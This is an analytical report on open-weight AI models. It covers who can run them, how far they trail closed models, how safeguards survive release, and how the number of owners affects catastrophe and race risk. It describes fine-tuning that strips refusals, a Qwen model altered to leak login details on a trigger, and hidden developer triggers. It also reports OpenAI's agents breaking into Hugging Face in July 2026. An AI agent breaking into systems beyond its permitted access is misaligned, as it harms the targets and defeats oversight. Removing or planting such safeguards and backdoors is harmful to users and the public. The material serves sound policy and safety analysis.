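For most firms, using a host is cheaper than owning chips, which cost the same whether they are busy or idle. A firm that used its chips 5% of the time would pay 20 times as much for each answer as a host that kept the same chips fully occupied. Running a private copy makes sense mainly for firms that use the model heavily and constantly, have secrets to protect, or have reason to fear that a supplier might refuse them. Hugging Face had reason to fear this during the July break-in, and the Manhattan Institute notes that the company could run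 GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

Companies that host open-weight models can still cut off customers who rent the models. To stop everyone who rents Kimi K3, a government would have to deal with the companies that host it, which are far fewer than the customers.

A company that hosts an open-weight model has less control over who uses it than a closed developer has over its own model. If Anthropic refuses a customer, nobody else can supply Claude to that customer without Anthropic's agreement. But a customer refused by Fireworks may be able to buy the same open-weight model from Together AI, and one refused by every host can still download the weights and run them if it can find the hardware.

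Large firms benefit most from this last option. A ten-person company that lost its host would probably have to use a smaller model, while a carmaker could rent or buy chips and soon run its own copy of Kimi K3. If cloud companies refused to rent to the carmaker, perhaps on a government's orders, it would need its own chips. Hosts therefore have the least control over firms like those in Critch's Production Web, which are large and rich and have factories to defend.

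The number of private copies running today would be a poor guide to how many owners could resist a shutdown. Many firms rent access from hosts because it is cheaper. If a government ordered the hosts to stop and these firms had time to prepare, those with enough money and hardware could run the model themselves. The relevant figure is therefore the number of firms able to run it, which must be much larger.

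### How much people use open models

OpenRouter publishes how much text each model on its service handles. Global Times' *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* reports a total of 172 trillion tokens for the week of 5–11 October 2026, with Chinese models handling 86.74 trillion and American models 18.97 trillion. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash alone handled 41 trillion, about eight times as many as Claude Opus 5.5. By Mozilla's count, eight of the ten most used models in August had open weights.

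These figures show that customers want open models, but not that those customers have become uncontrolled owners. Every request counted passed through at least one company that could have refused it, and people who run models on private hardware aren't counted.

Published figures for the Chinese share of OpenRouter's traffic in January and February 2026 range from 6–13% (Global Times, citing CNBC) to 61% (China Innovation Watch) and 72.7% (Lambert and Brand). Lambert and Brand count only the ten most used open models and leave out closed models, so their figure is bound to be higher than a share of all traffic. None of these figures covers the whole market, because companies with large contracts often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

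A token count also gives cheap work the same weight as valuable work. Closed providers took 96% of what customers spent on models through OpenRouter between May and September 2025, according to a Linux Foundation figure cited by Tom's Hardware. Open models have gained a good deal of ground since then, but they remain much cheaper. The Rockbridge study put the price of Chinese models' output at about one thirty-fourth of the top models', although over a full set of tests they cost about a quarter as much. An official at a South Korean startup told The Korea Herald that the company mainly used Qwen and DeepSeek for high-traffic services, where running costs matter most.

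This pattern fits some failure stories better than others. A firm that hands over its management to AI, as in Production Web 1a, might well pay for the best model available. Cheap models that handle huge volumes of traffic could be enough to cause gradual disempowerment.

### How far the copies are behind

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI puts it at four months. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months, using measurements up to 1 September 2026 from METR, a research nonprofit. METR gives models tasks that take a skilled person different amounts of time, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla also estimated that closed models could handle tasks of 8 to 12 hours.

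According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. These tasks included finding and exploiting software flaws, reverse-engineering code and breaking into web applications. Zhang cites an earlier Epoch estimate of six months to a year for AI in general. The lag seems to have shrunk, though some of the difference between these numbers comes from different methods.

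Suppose that the length of task a model can do doubles every four months, and that open models are four months behind. If the best closed model can do 8-hour tasks in January, the best open model can do 4-hour tasks. In May they can do 16 and 8 hours, and by the following January 64 and 32. The open model always manages tasks half as long, so the difference in hours keeps growing. The general formula is

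open model's task length ÷ closed model's task length = 2^(−lag ÷ doubling time)

If the open model lagged by seven months, the upper end of the institute's range, it would do tasks about 30% as long as the best closed model could, and if it lagged by a year, one-eighth as long. Someone who downloaded the open model in the first January and kept using it would still be limited to 4-hour tasks a year later, when the best closed model could do tasks 16 times as long.

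How much this matters depends on the task. Both of January's models can usually do work that takes a person three hours, so the closed model's advantage there may be worth little. Only the closed model can do work that takes six hours, but an open model will be able to in a little over two months. A four-month lag gives governments and security teams very little time to prepare for a new kind of attack.

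Mozilla's own growth rates differ from those in this example. It found that open models' task length was doubling every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the rates are probably too uncertain to project that far. Mozilla also campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer described the report to TIME as partly advocacy. The agreement with Epoch makes the 4.4-month figure more credible, but not the growth rates.

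The lag also varies with the subject. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biology that people usually learn in a laboratory. Zhang reports that it scored just 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The lag was therefore close to zero, but all the leading models were within five points of the estimated score of a human expert, so the test may not have been able to measure differences between them well. According to Zhang, Kimi K2.5 set records for searching the web when it came out in January 2026, so the open model was briefly ahead in that area.

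All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A developer may have a much stronger model that it hasn't released, so open models may be further behind the strongest existing models than behind the best ones on sale. This matters in scenarios where a state or company keeps its strongest AI for itself, though not for a customer choosing a supplier.

### The lag on affordable hardware

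The four-month figure compares models that run on hosts' servers. Most private owners would have to settle for less. Tom's Hardware gives scores from Mozilla's report on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests. The best open model was three points behind the best closed one. The best open model that fits on one server scored 52.6, about 10 points behind the leader, and the best that fits on one chip scored 40, about 23 points behind. (The index has since changed, so these scores can't be compared with current ones.)

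An owner with a single server is therefore more than four months behind, and one with a single chip is much further back. Most people may not be able to afford even that chip. Inkling-Small, a recent American open model, needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory in its compressed form, so it fits on one of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips but not on an 80-gigabyte chip. A home graphics card with 24 gigabytes can hold at most 48 billion weights at 4 bits each, which is under 2% of Kimi K3's weights.

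These limits loosen with time. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, a capability that needs 64 chips today would need 6 to 13 in a year and one to three in two years. This is a crude guess, because the cost of an answer and the memory a model needs don't have to fall together. It also depends on developers continuing to publish new small models. But it suggests that a frontier capability might take roughly two years to go from running on a large company's servers to running on a single expensive chip, and longer to run on an ordinary home computer.

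### A rough range

Many millions of people have probably downloaded an open-weight model or could easily do so. Most of the models they have are small. The owners of these small models could at worst add to the danger from reckless individuals, and only if the model contained dangerous knowledge.

Far fewer could run something like gpt-oss-120b all day. At the illustrative price above, this costs about as much as one junior employee, so hundreds of thousands of firms could probably afford it. Running Kimi K3 takes several hundred thousand dollars a year and some skilled engineers, which tens of thousands of companies, universities and government bodies might have. These numbers are guesses based on hardware costs.

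The number of owners who run their own near-frontier copy and use it heavily must be much lower, since hosts offer the same models for less. The evidence is consistent with a total of hundreds or a few thousand, including the hosts, but it is also consistent with other totals.

Even a few hundred more capable owners would be a large increase. Perhaps one or two dozen developers can train a model close to the frontier, and all of them are already owners. If open release adds several hundred owners that can run such a model without anyone's permission, it multiplies the total by at least ten. By this estimate, people who say that rival developers would supply the owners anyway are wrong about the number. They may still be right about how much the number matters, because nearly all of the added owners depend on a few developers for their next model.

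Open release adds far fewer developers. Most of the open models with over 100 billion weights that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were modified or converted Chinese models, according to Wallstreetcn. The main exceptions came from Nvidia, Thinking Machines and Arcee AI, a smaller company. An organisation that converts a Chinese model to run on its own chips hasn't shown that it could train the next model itself.

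### What would settle the count

Hugging Face could narrow the range more than anyone else by publishing how many distinct organisations download each model with over 100 billion weights. This count would still miss privately shared copies and downloads from ModelScope, but it would be more useful than a download total in the billions that includes repeat downloads by the same organisation's scripts.

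Companies that host open models could report how many customers use each one and how much of the traffic comes from the largest hundred customers. Cloud companies know which customers rent eight or more of the newest chips, but perhaps not which models they run. Internet scans can find private servers that their owners have left exposed, which would give a minimum count of private servers.

A survey could reach the firms missing from all these records. Mozilla's report drew on a survey of about 1,400 developers, and a similar survey of companies could ask which model they run, on whose chips, how heavily they use it, and whether they could continue if their host closed their account. Open release would have created about as many owners as its critics fear if thousands of companies said they could continue. If nearly all said they couldn't, the important additions would be a few dozen hosts,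 which governments could find.

People often overestimate how well they would cope, so it would be more convincing to see what customers do when a large host stops offering a popular model. Some would switch hosts, some would choose a different model and some would start running their own copy. The share who start running their own copy would show how many of today's renters could become uncontrolled owners within a few weeks. OpenAI's planned cut-off of Cursor in November will be an unusual example, because Cursor's new owner already has the chips.

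## What control a developer keeps after release

Owners who download a model don't need the developer's permission to use it. But the developer's choices about what the model learned and the terms of its release might still limit what owners do. How much they limit an owner depends on how hard the limits are to remove, how much the owner wants to remove them, and what the owner has to lose.

### Refusals

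Most large developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Every copy starts with those refusals, but further fine-tuning can weaken them. Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by the number of fine-tuning steps it survives. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text. Safeguard designers often report that their safeguards survive thousands of training examples or more. But according to Casper and colleagues, when outside researchers attacked such safeguards, even the best lasted only several hundred steps. The ones that lasted longer tended to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

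Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested whether retraining could remove the model's refusals. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company played an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't have trained such a model from scratch. The retrained model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities.

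OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. On one set of biological threat questions, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version beat OpenAI's estimate of an expert's score. The retrained version still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. The hacking training made little difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated attacks on computer networks without hints.

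OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of danger, at which a model would give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained gpt-oss was too. The justification for release was therefore the model's limited abilities, since retraining had overcome its refusals. A more capable model with the same refusals would lack that protection, and Wallace and colleagues warn that even small open models may reach the High level if progress continues.

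Many people have removed refusals in practice. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had deliberately retrained to have no safeguards. He searched for two words that uploaders use to advertise such models, so his count misses private copies and models with other labels, and it may include several repackaged copies of one model. The 7,000 are only about a quarter of one per cent of the 2.96 million public models that the site had by the following summer.

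That small share is less reassuring than it looks, because only one person has to do the work for each model. Tse and colleagues point out that once someone shares an altered version, many people can use it. A safeguard that takes ten times as much work to remove makes things harder only for the first person, since everyone else can download the result.

### Knowledge the model never had

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. With the strictest filter, they dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a list of suspect words, about 8% of the total. With a more careful filter, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. The checking took less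 than 1% of the computing used for training.

The filtered models matched an unfiltered one on general tests but did much worse on biology questions that serve as harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge. An attempt to teach them the missing subject used 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 305 million tokens. They resisted this retraining more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

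When the researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated encyclopedia text, the safeguards added after training soon stopped working, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge filtered out of their training data. A firm with no bad intentions, such as a bank, can therefore fine-tune a filtered model on its own records without accidentally giving it knowledge of virology.

The 10,000-step figure comes from the designers' own attacks, and outside testers have found earlier safeguards much weaker than their designers reported. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a better attack might work. They also doubt the number of steps is much of an obstacle, since each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. They think getting the text to train on would be harder. The harmless stand-in questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a dangerous collection would need experts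 willing to write it.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. An extra safeguard made this less effective, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. The model may not add much, though, because anyone who can find the right passage could read it themselves.

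OpenAI's results from filtering were less encouraging. It removed some hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several collections of biology text. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. One likely reason is that OpenAI left enough biology text for the model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues removed everything their filter caught.

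Filtering training data seems to work on knowledge but not on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues note that removing toxic text doesn't reliably stop a model from producing it. They suspect that a model needs precise facts to help with a weapon but not to be rude or obedient. Filtering can therefore help with only one of the two kinds of catastrophe. It might stop a reckless owner who lacks expertise, but the firms in Critch's Production Web don't need forbidden facts. They need AI that can plan, negotiate and write software, and a model without those abilities wouldn't be worth releasing.

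### A part the developer keeps

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people who would use it well, such as vaccine researchers. A developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but that would be expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio and Anthropic, proposes a cheaper method called GRAM. During training, text on a chosen subject updates a small separate part of the model, called a module, and has less effect on the rest. Deleting the module removes most of what the model learned about that subject.

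A developer could publish the weights without the module that provides one dangerous ability, and keep the complete model on its own servers for customers it had checked. It would have no control over the people who downloaded the published model, but it would still control who could use that ability.

The main test used models with 800 million weights and separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The researchers scored how well each model predicted text on a subject:

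compute ratio = training an ordinary model needs to predict the text equally well ÷ training the ordinary model received

A ratio of 1 means the model is as good as an ordinary one, 0.6 means it is as good as the ordinary one was 60% of the way through training, and 0 would mean perfect removal. GRAM and filtering did about equally well when every document had a label, but GRAM needed only one training run, while filtering needed five. When half the documents had no label, GRAM's ratio for the removed subjects was 0.60 and filtering's was 0.85, because a filter lets unlabelled documents through.

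At a ratio of 0.60, a model is still far from ignorant of the removed subject. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models predict much of a specialist text from a general grasp of language, and removal improved as model size rose from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Their test of durability was also mild. They tried to restore knowledge of each subject with about half a million tokens, some 600 times less text than O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a more determined attacker to recover part of that knowledge.

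Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of the strongest models. It also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate. Hacking is probably one of them, since finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the user means to repair it or exploit it.

A developer could keep more control by publishing most of a model and running the remaining layers on its own servers. Casper and colleagues consider this a possible stage before full release, since the developer could still monitor how people use the model and cut off their access. Splitting the model this way slows it down, and attackers might reconstruct the missing layers. It also wouldn't be an open-weight release, because nobody else could run the whole model independently.

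Developers report little use of these methods. Casper and colleagues read the documentation for the ten most-downloaded model families released between January and October 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, two of them in no more than three sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported testing what an attacker could do with fine-tuning. Some of the others may have done more than they documented.

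### Licences and signatures

A licence gives the developer grounds to sue but does not change the model itself. To enforce the licence, the developer has to discover the breach, show that the model is its own, and find the owner in a country whose courts will act. Moonshot learned that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5 because Cursor sold a product that Moonshot's employees could examine. An army, or a company that uses a model only internally, gives outsiders much less to examine.

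Several techniques might help a developer prove that a model is its own. One is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the model or its output. Casper and colleagues report that current watermarks on output can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression or fine-tuning. Other researchers have developed statistical tests of whether two models were trained independently. Testing a single pair takes little computation, but tracing the ancestry of every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, so the tests are most useful to a developer that already suspects someone of using its model. They also can't yet handle models merged from several parents.

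Digital signatures let users check whether a file is the one the developer published. Microsoft and Nvidia advise companies to do this before they test a model's behaviour, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Testing alone can miss a hidden fault. For example, researchers at ProjectDiscovery used only public data and a rented chip to alter one of Alibaba's Qwen models so that it leaked a software project's login details when it encountered a particular trigger.

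A company that checked the signature would know that this copy was not Alibaba's, so the signature protects owners from other people's changes. But an owner can still alter its own copy, and the altered model runs just as well without a signature. A record of origin therefore gives the developer no power over what happens to the file next.

A developer might also use hidden triggers to secretly influence copies of its model that it can no longer supervise. Help Net Security quotes a warning from F5 Labs, a security research group, that a developer may have fine-tuned a model for purposes outsiders can't see, particularly when the training data is secret. A hidden trigger would make a poor off switch, though, because it would have to reach each copy and the owner's fine-tuning might weaken it.

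### The break-in at Hugging Face

Closed developers keep the powers that open developers give up, but these powers don't always prevent harm. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Keeping the weights private stops other people from running a model, but it doesn't make the model safe when its developer runs it.

Closed weights made more difference afterwards. OpenAI could contain the agents because it was running them, and it could pause training while it looked for better safeguards. If a company's agents had done the same thing while running on a downloaded model, the company could have shut them down, but other owners might have kept running agents with the same fault, and pausing the developer's training would not have affected those agents.

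This gives closed models an advantage, but only if the developer notices the problem and is willing to act. The advantage is also limited to one company, since OpenAI could not have paused training at Google or Anthropic. The break-in is therefore better evidence about how to stop one owner's faulty system than about how to stop a race between companies.

The same incident shows why some owners, like Hugging Face during its investigation, want a model that no developer can restrict. A developer with more control over downloaded copies might have been able to stop the attackers' agents in the imaginary case, but might also have obstructed the defenders in the real incident.

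### Who is uncontrolled

Most casual users probably keep the defaults, because the defaults rarely bother them and changing them takes effort. A trained refusal may therefore deter someone who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity or in a moment of anger. But it works only if the person doesn't look for an altered version, which is as easy to download as the original. The count of 7,000 altered models doesn't measure how many people use them.

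Firms are easier to hold accountable because they have assets, customers and a legal address. A firm that breaches a licence can be sued, and one whose AI harms someone may have to pay damages. Microsoft and Nvidia tell companies that run open-weight models to supply their own filters, access limits and human oversight, because the developer's safeguards are "no longer universally enforceable". A cautious firm may set up better controls than the developer would have provided, but it can also relax them when they become expensive.

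A firm like those in the Production Web 1a scenario could obey every law and licence and still automate as fast as its competitors. A licence would help only if it had banned ordinary business use from the start.

Determined actors have little reason to respect refusals or licences. Casper cites a finding by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that tracks child sexual abuse images online. It found that people who make such images with AI prefer open models because they run offline with almost no moderation. For the strongest models, hardware is a bigger obstacle than any safeguard the developer adds, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups.

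Even determined attackers differ in their resources and abilities. Zhang wants developers to consider an attacker's money, equipment and technical skill, as well as how much it already knows about the subject, how well organised it is, and how long it can keep trying. A state weapons programme may have all of these, so filtering a model's training data would hardly slow it down. A small group with money and patience but no biologist might be unable to replace the knowledge the developer filtered out, so the developer's choices before release could still limit that group long afterwards.

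The developer has to make those choices with poor information. Zhang quotes the computer scientist David Krueger, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

Casual users, firms and determined actors are all "uncontrolled" in the narrow sense that the developer can't compel them. As a description of danger, the word fits determined actors best and casual users worst. Firms are the hardest to place because they still answer to governments. A government can order a firm in its territory to stop using a downloaded model, but it has to know that the firm has one, and it can't enforce the order by cutting off a supplier.

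## How the number of owners changes the chance of failure

If any one owner of an AI model could cause a catastrophe, 5,000 owners must be more dangerous than five. How much more dangerous depends on how independent their failures are and how dangerous each owner is.

### When one owner is enough

Suppose each of n owners has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. Each then has a chance 1 − p of not causing one. If the owners are independent, the chance that all of them avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so

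chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nobody knows p, the yearly chance that any one owner causes a failure. If p were 0.1%, a figure chosen only for illustration, and owners acted independently, the yearly chance of at least one failure would be about 0.5% with five owners and 99.3% with 5,000. With 20 developers it would be about 2%, and adding 400 owners who could each run a model close to the frontier would raise it to about 34%.

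*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) does the same kind of calculation for engineered plagues. If 180,000 people each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of making a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation would have an even chance of surviving 3.8 years. If making the plague also required $1 billion for staff and equipment, only 2,755 people and families could pay, and the median survival time would rise to 251 years. At $10 billion, only 228 could pay, which by the same arithmetic gives about 3,000 years. A free model may remove the cost of expertise, but as long as the laboratory remains expensive, the calculation should count only the people who can pay for one, rather than everyone who downloads the model.

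Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, builds a fuller model with one parameter for how lethal a civilisation's biotechnology is and another for its psychology and society. Using data from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, he gets a median survival time of decades to centuries for humanity, even with optimistic assumptions about psychology. He also calculates that after 80 times the median, only one civilisation in 10²⁴ would be left. This calculation halves the number of survivors 80 times, which assumes that the yearly danger never falls, but better vaccines or air filters would lower it.

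### Unequal owners

Real owners don't share a single p. A hospital that summarises patient records and a sect that wants to end the world are both owners, and the correct formula multiplies their separate chances:

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a failure and 4,995 other owners each have a one-in-a-million chance. The total chance is about 1%, twice that from the five developers alone but far below the 99.3% that would result if all 5,000 owners had a 0.1% chance. Adding one group with a 10% chance raises the total to about 11%. A rule that removed all 4,995 low-risk owners but missed that group would reduce the total by less than half a percentage point.

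The average p is misleading in this example. Adding the 4,995 nearly harmless owners cuts it from 0.1% to 0.0002%, even though the total danger doubles. For a reckless-owner story, it is therefore more useful to know whether open release reaches the few most dangerous people than how many people it reaches. A very large release probably reaches some of them, but they also need a good enough model and the means to act on its advice.

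### Copies with the same flaw

Owners are not independent if they run the same model. Suppose the 5,000 owners use five model families, and each family has a 0.1% chance per year of failing everywhere at once. The chance of at least one failure in a year is then about 0.5%, the same as for five independent owners, but each failure involves about a thousand copies.

On average, five systems fail each year in both cases. With independent owners, a few fail nearly every year, whereas shared flaws cause a thousand to fail together about once every 200 years. Shared flaws are much safer if one failure is enough to end civilisation. They are more dangerous if people can repair a few failures at a time but not a thousand.

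Most dangers combine the two. Let q be the chance that an owner causes a catastrophe for reasons of its own, such as malice or a careless modification, and c the chance that a whole family fails. With m families,

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ(1 − c)ᵐ

Suppose nine tenths of the original 0.1% risk comes from the shared model, so that c is 0.09% and q is 0.01%. With 5,000 owners and five families, the total is still about 40%, because the smaller independent risk is repeated 5,000 times and the larger shared risk only five times. The fact that owners share models is therefore little reassurance about deliberate misuse, which depends on the owner's intentions.

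Five families may also be fewer than five independent designs. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* describes a study of more than 350 language models, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent models would agree only a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, however, so even independent models would agree more often than that. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and it persisted across different companies and designs. The study shows that models tend to be wrong together on tests, but it doesn't estimate how often they would cause a disaster together.

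Other models of open release also leave out shared causes. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates how soon attackers and defenders would find substitutes for a withheld AI model. Commey assumes that the two groups find substitutes independently, and acknowledges that this rules out common shocks, such as a leak that reaches both groups on the same day.

### Well-meaning mistakes

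An owner can do something terrible without being malicious or careless. In 1859, many people in Australia could have released rabbits, but almost none did. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, released some because he thought a few would do little harm and "might provide a touch of home". The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to show how a group of people who all want the best can reliably do the wrong thing.

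In their model, an action has a true value for the world, and each person who could take it estimates that value with some random error. Anyone whose estimate is positive goes ahead. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good one. With 16% as p in the formula, the chance that somebody acts is about 50% with four people and about 87% with a dozen. Whether the action happens depends on the highest estimate in the group, which tends to exceed the true value by more as the group grows.

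The unilateralist's curse fits the decision to publish weights better than it fits most uses of them. If a dozen developers have similar models that would do more harm than good if released, only one has to misjudge this for the weights to be published, and nobody can reverse its decision. The risk here therefore depends on the number of developers. If they all relied on the same safety test, their errors would no longer be independent, and all of them might make the same decision for the same bad reason.

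One remedy is for each person to require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions, the best threshold is 0.54 with two people and 1 with four, instead of zero. Another remedy is to vote. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, and the moratorium held until a conference produced guidelines in February 1975. Both remedies require people who care about the common good, and a developer that publishes a model to take customers from a rival has no reason to raise its threshold.

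Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support them, because many advances came from people who ignored everyone else's disapproval. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites this as a reason to reject their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that a little more of it helped. The objection is a good argument against a general rule of conformity, but it is less persuasive for actions that can't be undone and might kill millions of people, because few past mavericks took such actions.

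### Getting everyone to stop

The curse also works in reverse when an outcome needs everybody's agreement, because any one party can then spoil it. If each of n parties independently keeps to an agreement with chance r,

chance that all comply = rⁿ

Suppose r is 99%. The chance that all parties comply is about 95% for five parties, about 13% for 200, and practically zero for 5,000. For 200 parties to have the same 95% chance as five, r would have to be about 99.97%.

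This calculation matters only if the agreement needs every party to comply. If 200 parties are each 99% reliable, about two will cheat on average, so an agreement that a single cheat would destroy will probably fail. But the chance that no more than five cheat is about 98%, so an agreement that can survive any five cheats is quite likely to hold.

One defector matters if it can do the damage alone, as with a weapon, or if it gains so much by continuing that the others have to follow. Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop training stronger models, and one secretly carried on. The other would probably resume as soon as it found out. A small firm that secretly kept using a downloaded model would give neither country a reason to resume.

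The parties also watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. News that a rival has cheated may lower everyone's r at once, while inspections and the fear of being blamed can raise it. A fixed r leaves out people's reasons for complying, which models of AI races are meant to explain.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known of these models. In it, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

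A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, skill decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the level of safety at which no team would gain by changing its own choice. The table shows the results of their formulas for illustrative values, with e fixed at 0.5.

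| What each team knows | µ | Risk with 2 teams | With 5 teams | With 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| Nobody's capability | 4 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own capability | 4 | 5% | 4% | 34% |
| Everyone's capability | 4 | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. The exception is a race that depends mostly on skill, in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams cut corners in such a race, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two. By the time there are ten, even fairly strong teams feel pressure to cut corners, and the risk rises steeply.

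If all the teams know each other's capabilities, only the best two matter. Let Δ be the gap between them and s the leader's level of safety. The second team could win by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and that is also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, the outcome is worth s(1 − e) to it. It has no reason to overtake as long as s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which means that the leader can afford

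safety = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. Suppose the best two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and e is 0.5. The leader's safety is 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40%. Adding a thousand teams with a capability of 0.2 changes nothing. Adding one with a capability of 0.8 cuts the gap to 0.1 and doubles the risk to 80%.

The theoretical model supports the claim that more teams mean more danger only because it assumes every new team comes from the same range of ability as the existing ones, and so has a fair chance of landing near the top. Most people who download an open-weight model are nowhere near the top, because they can't train the next one.

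The model assumes that there is one race with one winner and that only the winner can cause a disaster. This leaves out people outside the race, such as someone who uses last year's AI model to make a virus. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster would hurt every team equally. A country that expected to survive a rival's accident would take less care to avoid provoking one than the model predicts.

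### Races that never end

More recent models let competitors adjust their speed over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms each choose how fast to improve their AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the better of the two AIs gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Both firms race when the risk is low, and both hold back when it is high, even without a treaty, because they fear losing all future profits. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

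Two firms are therefore enough to produce either a permanent race or restraint. The danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety, so a distant follower adds nothing to it directly. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that knowing more about rivals tends to increase the danger. In their model, each team chooses its level of safety only once, so no team can use what it learns to catch a rival breaking a truce.

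*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers any number of developers, each of which gains from arriving early but bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. In the paper's example, three competing developers take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the share of computing they spend on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a published scenario, so the direction of the result deserves more attention than its size.

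Adding developers makes each one race harder if the industry's total danger at a given pace stays the same. If each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger, each may slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. A developer that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all developers, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown.

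### Openness inside the race

In Gan's model, complete openness ends the race between AI developers. If every developer published its findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier, and none could get ahead by spending more. Each would also know that its research advanced everyone's AI, so it would take the full danger into account. The developers then slow down to the pace they would have chosen together. Bostrom, by contrast, argued informally that openness would intensify a race by bringing competitors closer together.

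These conclusions are compatible if partial openness is worse than either extreme. Under partial openness, a developer can still win by a few months, so it has a strong reason to hurry, and its smaller lead leaves less time for safety. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late, that developers keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish. Publishing weights is even further from full openness, because it gives rivals a finished model but not the method for training a better one.

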